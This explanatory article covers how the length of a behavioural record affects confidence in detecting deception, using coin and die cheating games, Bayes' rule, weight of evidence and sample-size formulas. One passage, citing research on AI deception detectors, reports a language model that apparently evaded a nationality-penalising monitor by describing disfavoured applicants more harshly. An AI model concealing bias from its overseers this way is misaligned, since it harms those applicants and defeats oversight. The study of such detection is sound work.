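# How observation length affects confidence in detecting deception from behavioural records

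## What a behavioural record can and cannot show

Someone judging whether another person is deceptive usually has only that person's statements, reports and actions over some period to go on. Auditors, police officers, experimental economists and people who test AI systems all work from such material. How confident they can be in a verdict depends partly on how much behaviour they have seen. Working out how much difference this makes takes some probability theory and some care about what counts as "more" behaviour.

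In the simplest case, a person tosses a coin in private, tells an experimenter whether it was a win or a loss, and is paid for each win she reports. An honest player reports wins about half the time. A dishonest player reports her real wins and also reports some of her losses as wins. Her *cheat rate*, c, is the probability that she reports a losing toss as a win. Since wins and losses are equally likely, she reports a win with probability 1/2 + c/2, or (1 + c)/2. At c = 0.5, this is 75%. *Measuring Individual Dishonesty Using (Repeated) Probabilistic Lying Games* (Harmon, 2021) sets out the formal version, which assumes that nobody reports a win as a loss.

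No single report in this game proves a lie, because honest players win half their tosses. A long run of reports can be much stronger evidence. An honest player reports 75 or more wins in fewer than one in a million runs of a hundred tosses, while a player with c = 0.5 does so in about half of them.

### Deception and error

Deception here means intentionally causing a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* treats this as the traditional definition and adds that the deceiver must know or believe the belief to be false. In one of its examples, a speaker announces a talk on Lewis, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and a listener thinks of C. S. Lewis, forming a false belief that nobody intended. Some philosophers would still call that deception, but many keep the word for intentional cases and use "mislead" for unintentional ones.

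In the coin game, a player who misreads one toss in ten at random still reports wins half the time, because her mistaken wins and losses cancel out. An excess of wins therefore points to lying, luck, or errors that favour wins. In most other records, honest errors don't cancel out this way. In *When Cheating is an Honest Mistake*, Heyman, Vankrunkelsven and colleagues criticise the matrix task, one of the most popular laboratory measures of dishonesty, because a participant who mistakenly believes she has solved a puzzle can look like a cheat.

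A person can deceive without saying anything false, for example with a true statement that implies something false, by packing a bag as though for a holiday, or (on some accounts) by keeping silent. An observer who only checks whether each statement is true will miss all of these. False statements are not always deceptive, either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a paper on research into the inner workings of AI models, lists jokes, fiction and role play among the ways to say something false without lying.

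Intent is the hardest thing to infer from behaviour, and longer observation does not always help. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If the owner always responds in the same way, both explanations predict the same whining, so observing more of it does not help to distinguish them. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining regardless, that is some evidence for mere conditioning. They raise the same doubt about a language model that summarised loan applications under a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model began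 to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in harsher language. That could be planned concealment or a trained reflex, and the summaries alone are not enough to tell which.

### Weighing a report

A *behavioural record* is a stored series of an agent's statements, reports or actions. It does not include the agent's thoughts. In the coin game, the record is the list of a player's reports. An *observation* is a part of the record that the observer scores separately, such as the report of a single toss.

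Suppose that one player in ten cheats at c = 0.5 and the others are honest. The *base rate*, which is the share of deceivers in the population a player comes from, is then 10%. It serves as the probability that she is deceptive before anyone looks at her record. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability if the agent is deceptive divided by its probability if the agent is honest. A reported win has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. A reported loss has a ratio of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so it is evidence that the player is honest.

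The observer combines the base rate with the observation by multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio. After one reported win, odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9. The *posterior probability*, meaning the probability of deception given both the base rate and the record, is 1.5/10.5, or about 14%. After one reported loss, it would be about 5%.

These ratios hold only for the kind of cheating the observer is testing for. If the player cheats on a tenth of her losses, a reported win has a ratio of 1.1. If she cheats on every loss, a reported win has a ratio of 2 and a reported loss has a ratio of zero. A single admitted loss therefore rules out constant cheating but is only weak evidence against occasional cheating.

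Observers often need a yes-or-no rule as well as a probability. The *false positive rate* of a rule is the probability that it flags an honest agent, and its *power* is the probability that it flags a deceptive one. A rule that flags anyone who reports a win on a single toss has a power of 75% against the c = 0.5 cheat, but it also flags half of all honest players. A rule that flags anyone who reports at least fifteen wins in twenty tosses has a false positive rate of about 2% and a power of about 62%. To work out the probability that a flagged player is a cheat, the observer also needs the base rate.

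### Lies, dispositions and groups

"Is this statement a lie?", "Is this agent disposed to deceive?" and "Are some people in this group lying?" are separate questions that call for different data. An observer can have overwhelming evidence on one of them and almost none on another.

A long record can show how often a player cheats, but not which of her reported wins are lies. Suppose the record is so long that nobody doubts she cheats at c = 0.5. Of every four tosses, on average, two are true wins, one is a loss that she reports as a win, and one is a loss that she admits. Any given reported win is therefore a lie with probability one third, however many further tosses the observer collects. Evidence about that particular toss, such as footage from a hidden camera, would help. Without such evidence, people fall back on their impression of the speaker, which is weak evidence. *In their own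 words*, a study of fraud victims, cites a meta-analysis of 206 experiments in which unaided judges correctly classified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. The judges therefore called 39% of the truths lies, so a verdict of "lie" has a likelihood ratio of 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2. If one statement in ten is a lie, that verdict raises the probability from 10% to roughly 12%.

Repeated observation can reveal a disposition. Harmon separates a person's general propensity to cheat from the lies she happens to tell in the rounds on record, and estimates the propensity, for a fair coin, as twice the share of reported wins minus one. The estimate is unbiased even from a single toss, but one toss can only give a cheat rate of 1, for a reported win, or −1, for a reported loss, and a negative rate is impossible. These errors cancel out when averaged over many people, but a precise estimate for one person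 requires more tosses. For an honest player, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.22 after twenty tosses and 0.1 after a hundred.

In Harmon's analysis, the error comes from both luck with the coin and variation in the person's choices. Someone who cheats half the time on average may cheat more or less often in the rounds observed. A camera on the coin would remove only the luck, so even an observer who can identify every lie still needs a fair number of occasions to measure the person's disposition to cheat. Harmon assumes that this disposition holds steady, since if it changed from round to round there would be no stable propensity to estimate.

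The same distinction applies to tests of language models. Smith and colleagues discuss MASK, a benchmark originally presented as a way to measure how prone a model is to lie, not to judge individual answers. Other researchers have since used it to evaluate deception detectors, which need a verdict on each answer. A score can be informative about the model overall even when the individual labels are doubtful, for instance because the model took its instructions as a role to play.

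For a group, the observer can record many people briefly instead of one person at length. Suppose a thousand people toss a coin once each and 600 report a win. An honest group would report about 500 wins, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 600 is too many to attribute to chance, and some of these people lied. If about 500 people really won, about 100 of the 500 who lost lied, which puts the average cheat rate near 0.2. The data don't show which people lied. Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) designed their original experiment, which used a die instead of a coin, to hide each person's lie while revealing the pattern across the group.

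With one report per person, even modest claims about who lies require a great many people. In *Who lies?*, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 16 studies with a total of 5,002 participants to estimate precisely the link between cheating and the personality trait of honesty-humility. Earlier work had measured this link only roughly. Their method could show a tendency among people who score high or low on the trait, which falls short of a finding about any one participant.

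### More minutes or more occasions

"Longer observation" can mean more minutes of one episode or more separate occasions. In the coin game, a player who reports on twenty tosses supplies twenty observations, while a player who insists twenty times that she won the same toss supplies only one, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Her insistence adds no evidence unless cheats and honest winners differ in how they insist.

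An hour-long interview about one event is more like one claim repeated than its length suggests. If the story is false, it is probably false throughout, so the observer cannot count each minute as a separate chance to catch a lie. Extra minutes can still help, because the speaker may contradict herself or mention a detail that someone can check, but they mostly provide evidence about whether this story is true. To learn whether the speaker habitually deceives, the observer needs other occasions on which she had both the opportunity and a reason to lie.

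Behaviour on separate occasions is not necessarily independent. Harmon allows for a lie in one round to affect the next, and for part of the analysis assumes only that rounds far enough apart are independent. A researcher may also want to drop early rounds, when players are still learning the game, or late ones, when they are tired.

### Felt confidence and supported probability

When an observer says she is 90% sure, she is describing a feeling, which can differ widely from the posterior probability that the base rate and the record support. In *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (1997), DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues combined 18 independent samples of people judging truths and lies. The average correlation between judges' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Judges who had a closer relationship with the speaker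 felt more confident, about truths and lies alike. More confident judges also tended to believe people more, whether or not those people were telling the truth. On this evidence, an observer's confidence is not a reason to give her judgement more weight, even if she has known the suspect for years.

The amount of evidence seems to affect people's confidence less than it should. In *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1990) reported on experiments with Dale Griffin and distinguished the strength of evidence, such as how lopsided a sample is, from its weight, such as how large the sample is. People responded too much to strength and too little to weight, so they overestimated the probability of a hypothesis when the sample was small and extreme, and underestimated it when the sample was large and moderate.

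In the coin game, 70 wins in 100 tosses is much stronger evidence of cheating than five wins in five, although the shorter record looks more suspicious. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of the independent tosses gives nearly 2,000 for the long record and about 7.6 for the short one. With a base rate of 10%, the posterior probability that the player is a c = 0.5 cheat is above 99% for the long record. For the short record it is 46%, so that player is still slightly more likely to be honest.

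Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found that as people predicting football games received more information, their confidence rose more than their accuracy did. In Tversky's experiments, by contrast, people with large samples were too cautious. The results probably differ because the two studies added different kinds of information. A larger sample in Tversky's experiments meant more draws from the same source, like more tosses of the coin. The football judges got more facts about each game, which is closer to more minutes of one interview, and Tsai and colleagues suggest that they failed to allow for their own limited ability to use the extra facts. Neither study was about deception, but if the parallel holds, an observer can be underconfident about a long list of separate reports and overconfident after a long conversation.

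## How evidence adds up over many observations

The comparison of 70 wins in 100 tosses with five wins in five relied on multiplying the likelihood ratios of the separate tosses. This is correct only if the tosses are independent in a particular sense that follows from Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Write D for "the player is deceptive", H for "the player is honest" and x for what the observer saw. The vertical bar means "given". Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis after the observation:

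P(D | x) = P(x | D) × P(D) / P(x)

P(H | x) = P(x | H) × P(H) / P(x)

The awkward term is P(x), the overall probability of seeing x, which observers can seldom work out directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* avoids it by dividing one equation by the other, so that P(x) cancels:

P(D | x) / P(H | x) = [P(x | D) / P(x | H)] × [P(D) / P(H)]

This is why multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio worked for a single report. The base rate affects only the starting odds, and the player's behaviour affects only the likelihood ratio.

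Now let x consist of two reports, x₁ and x₂. The probability that a deceptive player makes both is P(x₁ | D) × P(x₂ | D and x₁). If her first report does not help the observer predict her second, given that she is deceptive, the last term is P(x₂ | D). If the same holds for an honest player, the likelihood ratio of the pair is the ratio for x₁ times the ratio for x₂. Independence under only one hypothesis does not guarantee this. Each further report contributes one more factor under the same conditions.

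When an observer doesn't know whether or how often a player cheats, the player's reports are not independent for her. A run of reported wins makes cheating more probable, which makes another reported win more probable. Multiplying the reports' likelihood ratios requires only that the reports be independent given that the player is honest, and given that the player cheats at a particular rate. If something else links the reports, such as a biased coin, multiplying can badly overstate the evidence.

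The order of the reports does not affect the product, so the observer needs only the number of wins, k, and the number of tosses, n. The likelihood ratio of the whole record is (1 + c)^k × (1 − c)^(n − k). For fifteen wins in twenty tosses and c = 0.5, that is 1.5^15 × 0.5^5, or about 13.7. This raises a base rate of 1% to a posterior probability of about 12%, and a base rate of 50% to about 93%.

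With 150 wins in 200 tosses, the proportion is the same but the ratio is 13.7 to the tenth power, or about 2 × 10^11. Even with a base rate of 1%, the odds that this player is a cheat rather than honest are about two billion to one.

### Weight of evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On the log-odds scale, a reported win adds ln 1.5, or 0.41, and an admitted loss subtracts 0.69. A base rate of 1% corresponds to log-odds of −4.6. Fifteen wins and five losses together add about 2.6, which brings the total to −2.0, or the same 12% probability.

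The statistician I. J. Good did most to promote this scale, under the name "weight of evidence". Good had been Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, and in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) he credited the scale to Turing, who used it in codebreaking to keep a running score for one hypothesis against another. Good also noted that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used both the logarithm and the phrase in 1878.

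His unit was the "ban", a factor of ten in the odds, named after Banbury, where the score sheets were printed. A tenth of a ban, or deciban, is a factor of about 5/4, which Good thought was about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive. A reported win at c = 0.5 is worth a little under two decibans, and the record of fifteen wins in twenty is worth about eleven.

On the log-odds scale, the same amount of evidence always covers the same distance, which is not true of probabilities. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* notes that log-odds do not compress the large differences near 0 and 1. Moving from 1% to 50% takes 4.6 log units of evidence, as does moving from 50% to 99% or from 99% to 99.99%. A plot of the posterior probability over time will therefore flatten near the top, although evidence may still be arriving at the same rate.

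Peirce himself worried about adding up evidence. In "The Probability of Induction", which Project Gutenberg reproduces, he imagines someone guessing the colour of a hidden bean by drawing other beans from the same bag and returning each one. He thought it plainly wrong that drawing 1,010 black and 990 white beans should justify the same belief as drawing twenty black beans and no white ones. Yet this follows if each black bean is an argument for black and each white bean an equal argument for white, since black leads by twenty in both cases.

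The difficulty disappears in the coin game because a win and a loss do not cancel. Together they multiply the odds of cheating by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so a long balanced stretch is evidence of honesty. Twenty wins in twenty tosses favour a c = 0.5 cheat over an honest player by about 3,300 to 1. With 1,010 wins in 2,000 tosses, wins also exceed losses by twenty, but the same likelihood ratio is about 10^−120. Only the excess would matter if the observer were comparing two mirror-image hypotheses, such as a 60% and a 40% chance of a win.

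### How fast the evidence grows

To predict how much evidence a record of a given length will supply, the observer needs an average per toss. The average of the likelihood ratios themselves is a poor guide. For an honest player it is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, and if tosses are independent, the average ratio for a whole record is also exactly 1, whatever its length. Yet the typical honest player's ratio falls towards zero as the record grows, and is already below 0.06 with ten wins in twenty tosses. The average stays at 1 because a few lucky players have enormous ratios. QuantEcon's *Likelihood Ratio Processes*, a lecture with computer simulations, calls this a "peculiar property" of likelihood ratios.

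Averages of the logarithms behave much better. If the player cheats at c = 0.5, three quarters of her reports are wins and one quarter are losses, so the average change in the log-odds per toss is

0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.131.

This is the *relative entropy* of the cheat's reports with respect to an honest player's, the average log likelihood ratio that one observation contributes when the player is a cheat. It is also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, after two statisticians who, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, introduced it to tell statistical populations apart. Turing had already calculated the same quantity in 1940 or 1941 to judge whether a codebreaking procedure would be worth running.

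Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when both hypotheses give every outcome the same probability. Otherwise, new evidence moves the log-odds towards the truth on average. The size of this average shift usually depends on which hypothesis is true. For an honest player, the log-odds of cheating fall by an average of 0.144 per toss, slightly faster than they rise for a cheat.

Going from 1% to 99% confidence that a player is cheating takes 9.2 log units of evidence. A player who cheats at c = 0.5 produces an average of 0.131 units per toss, so this takes about 70 tosses. The base rate only changes the starting point. Starting from 50%, it would take about 35 tosses to reach 99%.

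When each observation is more informative, considerably fewer are needed. QuantEcon simulated choosing between two distributions with a relative entropy of about 0.76 per observation when one of them is true. After 30 observations, picking the hypothesis with the higher likelihood gave the wrong answer about 0.4% of the time. In the coin game at c = 0.5, the same rule is wrong about 7.5% of the time after 30 tosses if half the players are cheats.

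### The spread around the average

Individual players' results vary around the average. For a c = 0.5 cheat, the amount each toss adds to the log-odds has a standard deviation of about 0.48. Over n independent tosses, the total averages 0.131n and has a standard deviation of 0.48√n. Because n grows faster than √n, luck matters less in long records, but it dominates short ones. After ten tosses, the total averages 1.3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 22% of such cheats have a record that favours honesty.

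At 70 tosses, when the average cheat reaches 99%, the standard deviation is about 4 log units, so about half of the cheats are still below 99%. About one in five have 49 wins or fewer, so their posterior probability is 67% or lower. The observer would need about 145 tosses for roughly 95% of these cheats to pass 99%, about twice as many as the average cheat needs. After 280 tosses, fewer than one in a thousand would still be below 99%.

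Turing found that if the total weight of evidence follows a bell curve and is measured in natural logarithms, its variance is exactly twice its mean. The coin game roughly follows this rule. At 70 tosses, the rule gives a standard deviation of 4.3, and the actual value is 4.0.

In *Weight of Evidence*, Good illustrates the rule with an investigation expected to supply 16 decibans, a likelihood ratio of 40. There is one chance in six that it supplies less than 4 decibans, a ratio of about 2.5, and one chance in 740 that it favours the wrong hypothesis by more than 100 to 1. He thought this spread was much larger than most people would guess, and called it disturbing when the application was radar.

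### Why small cheat rates take so long

When the cheat rate c is small, the average weight of evidence per toss is roughly proportional to c². Each reported win adds about c − c²/2 to the log-odds of cheating, and each admitted loss adds about −c − c²/2. A cheat's reported wins outnumber her admitted losses by an average of c per toss, so the average contribution per toss is about c × c − c²/2 = c²/2.

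When a player cheats only occasionally, there are fewer surplus wins, and each win is weaker evidence of cheating because an honest player would win almost as often. Halving the cheat rate therefore roughly quadruples the number of tosses needed to detect cheating with the same confidence.

| Cheat rate | Relative entropy per toss | Average number of tosses from 1% to 99% | Lies told by then |
|---|---|---|---|
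| 0.5 | 0.131 | 70 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.0201 | 460 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 1,800 | 92 |
| 0.05 | 0.00125 | 7,300 | 184 |

The last column counts the losses that the player has reported as wins. This number grows as the cheat rate falls, so an occasional cheat tells more lies before the evidence is strong enough to identify her, though over a much longer period. When the average evidence reaches 99%, Turing's rule gives a spread of about 4.3 log units for any small c. About half of the c = 0.1 cheats are still below 99% after 1,800 tosses.

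Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare prove a general version of the square law that applies beyond coins. When a small share λ of some other behaviour is mixed into the honest pattern, the relative entropy is approximately λ²/2 times a constant that measures how much the other behaviour differs from honesty. A cheat in the coin game fits this description with λ = c, because she reports a win whatever the result on a share c of her tosses and behaves like an honest player on the rest. For a fair coin, the constant is 1.

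The constant is larger when honest wins are rarer. Suppose that only a six on a fair die pays, which makes the constant 5, and that the player reports a fifth of her other throws as sixes. She then reports a six one third of the time, which matches a loaded die that Good uses as an example. Each six has a likelihood ratio of 2, and every other number has a ratio of 4/5. The relative entropy is about 0.082, four times the coin's value at the same cheat rate. Raising the probability that she is cheating from 1% to 99% therefore takes about 110 throws on average, compared with 460 for the coin. An experimenter who can choose the game may gain more by making honest wins rare than by adding rounds, provided that people still cheat as often.

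### Assuming the wrong cheat rate

All these figures assume that the observer is testing for the player's true cheat rate. Suppose instead that she tests for c = 0.5 and the player cheats at c = 0.1, reporting wins 55% of the time. The average change in the log-odds is then

0.55 × ln 1.5 + 0.45 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.089.

The log-odds of cheating fall on average, even though the player is a cheat. If the observer starts at 50%, the average log-odds after 100 tosses correspond to about a 0.01% probability that the player is cheating. With more tosses, she tends to become more confident that the player is honest.

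QuantEcon treats this as a case where neither hypothesis is true. The log-odds then move on average towards whichever hypothesis is closer to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. A player who reports 55% wins is much closer to an honest player's 50% than to the 75% of a cheat with c = 0.5. The two hypotheses are equally close at about 63% wins, so a test for c = 0.5 tends to clear anyone whose cheat rate is below about 0.26.

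At the balance point the average movement is zero, but the spread still grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 1,000 tosses the standard deviation is about 17 log units, so chance alone can make an observer almost certain in either direction.

Assuming too low a cheating rate does less harm than assuming too high a rate. If the observer tests for c = 0.1 and the player cheats at c = 0.5, the log-odds still rise, by about 0.045 per toss. The observer's probability that she is cheating goes from 1% to 99% after about 200 tosses on average, instead of the 70 needed when testing for the correct rate. The most fragile assumption is that cheats lie about every loss, because an observer who makes it will rule out cheating the first time a player admits a loss, even if she lies about nine in ten.

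### Averaging over possible rates

An observer who doesn't know the cheat rate can calculate the likelihood ratio of the whole record for each of many possible rates. She then averages these ratios, weighting each by how plausible its rate was before she saw the record. Good (1979) reports that Turing noticed a special case of this "weighted average of factors" during the Second World War.

When the cheating rate is unknown, the observer has to multiply the ratios within each possible rate first and then average across rates. Averaging first would wrongly treat the tosses as independent, because a cheat's early reports give information about how often she cheats, and so about her later reports. If every rate from 0 to 1 has equal weight, the average ratio is 1.5 for a single win and 0.5 for a single loss, so multiplying those averages toss by toss would reproduce the test for c = 0.5.

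| Record | Ratio assuming c = 0.5 | Ratio assuming c = 0.1 | Average over rates from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 wins in 20 | 13.7 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 110 wins in 200 | 2 × 10^−8 | 2.7 | 0.44 |
| 150 wins in 200 | 2 × 10^11 | 8,300 | 4 × 10^10 |
| 550 wins in 1,000 | 2 × 10^−39 | 150 | 12 |

With 110 wins in 200 tosses, the test for c = 0.5 favours honesty by about 50 million to one, while the average favours it by only about two to one. The average gives the far more reasonable result, since 110 wins is the expected number for a cheat with c = 0.1 and is not very unusual for an honest player. At 1,000 tosses with the same share of wins, the average favours cheating by 12 to one.

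Averaging gives the observer a ratio of 6.4 in the first row, instead of the 13.7 she would have got by correctly guessing c = 0.5. The loss is modest because the average can't be smaller than the ratio for the true rate multiplied by that rate's weight. With ten equally weighted rates, one of them correct, she loses at most a factor of ten, or 2.3 log units, however long the record. Making up a loss of that size takes about 18 tosses against a c = 0.5 cheat and about 460 against a c = 0.1 cheat. Guessing a single wrong rate can weaken her evidence on every toss.

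The observer can also update the weights, which shift towards the rates that best predicted the record. Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022), in *A Reputation Game Simulation*, used this kind of representation for simulated agents who judge one another's honesty. Each agent stores a spread of possible honesty rates for every other agent, in a form that amounts to a count of the honest and dishonest statements it believes the other has made. The spread narrows as statements accumulate.

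The choice of rates to include is still a judgement, and it can determine the conclusion drawn from a long record. Good gives the example of a casino game in which a player draws from an urn of 100 black and white balls, wins if the ball is black, and returns it each time. Suppose 90,000 draws produce 45,300 wins, which is two standard deviations above the 45,000 expected from a fair urn. A fair urn would produce a result at least that far from 45,000 less than 5% of the time, so many researchers would call this significant evidence of unfairness. But the least unfair urn that favours the player has 51 black balls and should produce about 45,900 wins. The observed record is about 400 times as likely with the fair urn as with that one, and the ratio is even larger for the other unfair urns.

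In the coin game, a cheat rate of 0.02 produces 51% wins on average. An observer who considers only cheat rates of 0.02 and above would count the same 45,300 wins as strong evidence of honesty. If she also considered a player who lies about one loss in 150, she would find the record about seven times more likely from that player than from an honest one.

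## How many observations a planned test needs

With too few tosses, an observer will miss most cheats or flag too many honest players, but every extra toss takes time and money. A planned test therefore needs enough tosses to limit how often the verdict will be wrong. The average weight of evidence per toss is only a rough guide to that number, because about half of all cheats will produce less evidence than average.

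### Setting the error rates first

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the standard method in 1933. The observer fixes the number of observations and the highest false positive rate she will accept, then picks the rule with the most power within that limit. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule flags a player when the likelihood ratio of the player's record passes a threshold.

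In the coin game, every additional win raises the likelihood ratio, whatever the cheat rate. The best rule is therefore to flag anyone who reports at least t wins. The observer can choose t by looking only at what honest players do, but she has to guess a cheat rate to decide how many tosses to ask for.

A wrong guess therefore does less harm than in the earlier test for c = 0.5, which tended to clear players who cheated only occasionally. A threshold based on honest players' results moves closer to 50% wins as the record grows, so it eventually catches players who cheat at any rate. In a short test, a low cheat rate is still easy to miss. The false positive rate holds only if the observer checks the results once, at the planned end, because checking after every toss gives an honest player many chances to be wrongly flagged.

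### The sample-size formula

An honest player's wins in n tosses average n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. For large n they roughly follow a bell curve. Let z_α be the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell curve exceeds with probability α. To keep the false positive rate at α, the observer sets the threshold at

t = n/2 + z_α × √n/2.

A cheat's wins average n(1 + c)/2, with a standard deviation of √(n(1 − c²))/2. If the test may miss a share β of cheats, the threshold must lie z_β standard deviations below the cheat's average:

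t = n(1 + c)/2 − z_β × √(n(1 − c²))/2.

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

n = (z_α + z_β × √(1 − c²))² / c².

For a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. With c = 0.5, the formula gives 22.5, so the observer needs about 23 tosses. With c = 0.1, the observer needs about 617, because the formula has c² in the denominator, which is the square law from the previous section.

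The bell curve is an approximation, and wins come in whole numbers, so it is worth checking the answers against the exact binomial probabilities.

| Cheat rate | Target false positive rate and power | Tosses by the formula | Wins needed to flag | Actual false positive rate and power | Tosses that meet both targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% and 80% | 23 | 16 | 4.7% and 80.4% | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% and 80% | 59 | 42 | 0.08% and 79.8% | 61 |
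| 0.5 | 1% and 99% | 76 | 49 | 0.8% and 98.5% | 80 |
| 0.1 | 5% and 80% | 617 | 330 | 4.5% and 78.7% | about 620 |

The formula is never off by more than a few tosses here. In a short record, an extra toss can make the test worse. With a 24th toss, the observer must raise the threshold from 16 wins to 17 to keep the false-positive rate under 5%, and the power drops from 80% to 77%.

The guess about the cheat rate matters far more than the rounding. The 23-toss test detects only 41% of players who cheat at c = 0.3 and 12% of those who cheat at c = 0.1. Reaching 80% power against c = 0.3 requires about 67 tosses. Experimenters often take their guess from earlier studies. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig) combined 565 experiments on dishonesty and found substantial evidence of publication bias in almost every measure. If published cheat rates are too high, a test planned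 around them will have too few tosses.

### How quickly the error rates fall

In a fairly long record, each additional toss cuts the error rates by a roughly constant proportion, so they fall exponentially. How fast they fall depends on which error the observer wants to reduce.

If she keeps the false positive rate at 5% and uses all the extra tosses to catch more cheats, the share of cheats she misses falls at a rate given by the relative entropy of an honest player's reports with respect to a cheat's. This result is known as Stein's lemma. At c = 0.5 the rate is 0.144 per toss, so the share she misses falls tenfold every 16 tosses. If she instead keeps the power at 80% and uses the extra tosses to protect honest players, the rate is 0.131 per toss, and the false positive rate falls tenfold about every 18 tosses.

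Reducing both errors together is much slower than reducing only one. The fastest rate at which both can fall is called the Chernoff information. At c = 0.5 it is only 0.035 per toss, so a tenfold drop in both errors takes about 66 tosses. To reduce only one error, an observer can set the threshold close to one group's average result, where the other group's results rarely fall. To reduce both, she has to set it between the two averages, at about 63% wins, which players of either kind reach more easily by luck.

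These rates describe very long records. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) point out in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that the rates guarantee nothing about a record of any particular length. In the table, lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% takes 36 more tosses by the formula, but 30 more by the long-run rate alone.

### A minimum for any method

The formula gives the length that one particular test needs. It is also possible to calculate a length below which every test must fail, however cleverly someone reads the record. The calculation uses the *squared Hellinger distance*, a measure of how little two patterns of behaviour overlap:

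h² = 1 − Σ √(P(x | D) × P(x | H)),

where the sum runs over every possible observation x. It is 0 if deceptive and honest agents behave identically and 1 if they never do the same thing. For a single toss at c = 0.5, it is 1 − (√0.375 + √0.125), or about 0.034.

Suppose half the players are cheats and the observer has to say which kind each player is. Lin and Chen (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, give a proof that any method will be wrong with a probability of at least (1 − h²)^(2n)/4. From this they derive a simpler bound. To be wrong no more than a share δ of the time, the observer needs at least

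n = ln(1/(4δ)) / (4h²)

independent observations. For c = 0.5 and an error of 1%, this gives 24 tosses, and the first expression gives a stricter minimum of 47. The planned test needs 80 to keep both error rates within 1%, so the bound is loose, but it can still expose an impossible claim. Nobody can sort these players with 99% accuracy from 40 reports each, unless they also use something other than the reports.

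The same distance, h, gives a quick estimate of how many observations a test needs. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), bringing the sum of the two error rates below 1/10 takes 1/h² observations, up to a constant factor. For c = 0.5, 1/h² is about 29 tosses, while the bell-curve formula gives 38 if each error rate is 5%.

For small c, h² is close to c²/8, which gives the square law again. But if, on a share s of occasions, a deceiver does something that honest agents never do, h² is about s/2, so the number of observations needed grows with 1/s instead of 1/s². Detecting a player who lies about one loss in a hundred takes about 62,000 tosses for a 5% false positive rate and 80% power. An agent who gives herself away with such an act on one occasion in a hundred can be detected with the same power in only 161 occasions.

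### One report from each person

Many experiments on dishonesty collect a single report from each participant. The sample-size formula then applies to the group. Twenty-three people who each toss once provide as much evidence about the group's average cheat rate as 23 tosses by one person provide about that person's rate.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the result. Students earned the number they reported in Swiss francs, except that a 6 earned nothing. Among 389 first-time participants, 35% reported a 5 and 27% a 4, although each should come up about 17% of the time. Only 6.4% reported a 6. The group reported 136 fives, whereas an honest group would have reported about 65, with a standard deviation of about 7.

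The experimenters used these shares to estimate how many people of each kind there were. If nobody lies to earn less, everyone who reported a 6 was honest. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so they made up at most 6 × 6.4%, or 39%, of the group. A similar calculation from the excess of fives gives an upper limit of 22% for people who would report a 5 whatever they rolled. Others seem to have lied only partly, since there were also more fours than honest reporting would produce.

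If everyone who rolled a 5 reported it, a person who reported a 5 is only slightly more likely than not to have lied.

Pascual-Ezama, Prelec and colleagues, in *Cheaters, Liars, or Both?*, found a way to check this kind of inference. They asked participants to toss a virtual coin on their own phones, using either a suggested website or a similar one of their choice. A white result earned them an extra five dollars. The researchers had built the suggested website, which recorded the real results.

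In the laboratory, 72 of 93 participants (77%) reported white. An observer who saw only the reports would estimate an average cheat rate of 0.55. The website's records showed that 41 people had actually tossed white the first time. Of the other 52, 31 claimed the money anyway, so the actual rate was 0.60, close to the estimate. A reported white was still weak evidence that any one person had cheated, since only 31 of the 72 people who reported it had been dishonest.

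The records also showed differences that such reports could not have shown, however many there were. Some participants tossed black and lied. Others kept tossing until they got white, which broke the rules but made the report true in a sense. A third group claimed the money so quickly that they could not have tossed. Sorting people into these groups took some judgement. For example, the researchers excluded 16 laboratory participants who took longer than five seconds and did not visit the study's website, because they might have used another one.

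### Several rounds from each person

A second report from the same person adds some information. In the Zurich experiment, 111 people took part in two separate sessions. Of the 35 who reported a 5 the first time, 66% reported a 5 again, compared with 38% of the 53 people whose first report had earned them three francs or less. First reports of 4 were about as suspicious as first reports of 5, since 65% of the people who made them reported a 5 the second time.

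Twenty-five people earned three francs or less the second time. Their first reports were spread almost evenly over the six results, as honest reports would be. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi took this as a sign that these people were honest both times, and estimated from it that at least 35% of the repeat participants were honest both times.

People also became less honest with experience. The share reporting a 5 rose from 32% to 52% between the two sessions. A person's behaviour may therefore change over a longer record, and her average over many sessions may not describe how she behaved in the first or the last.

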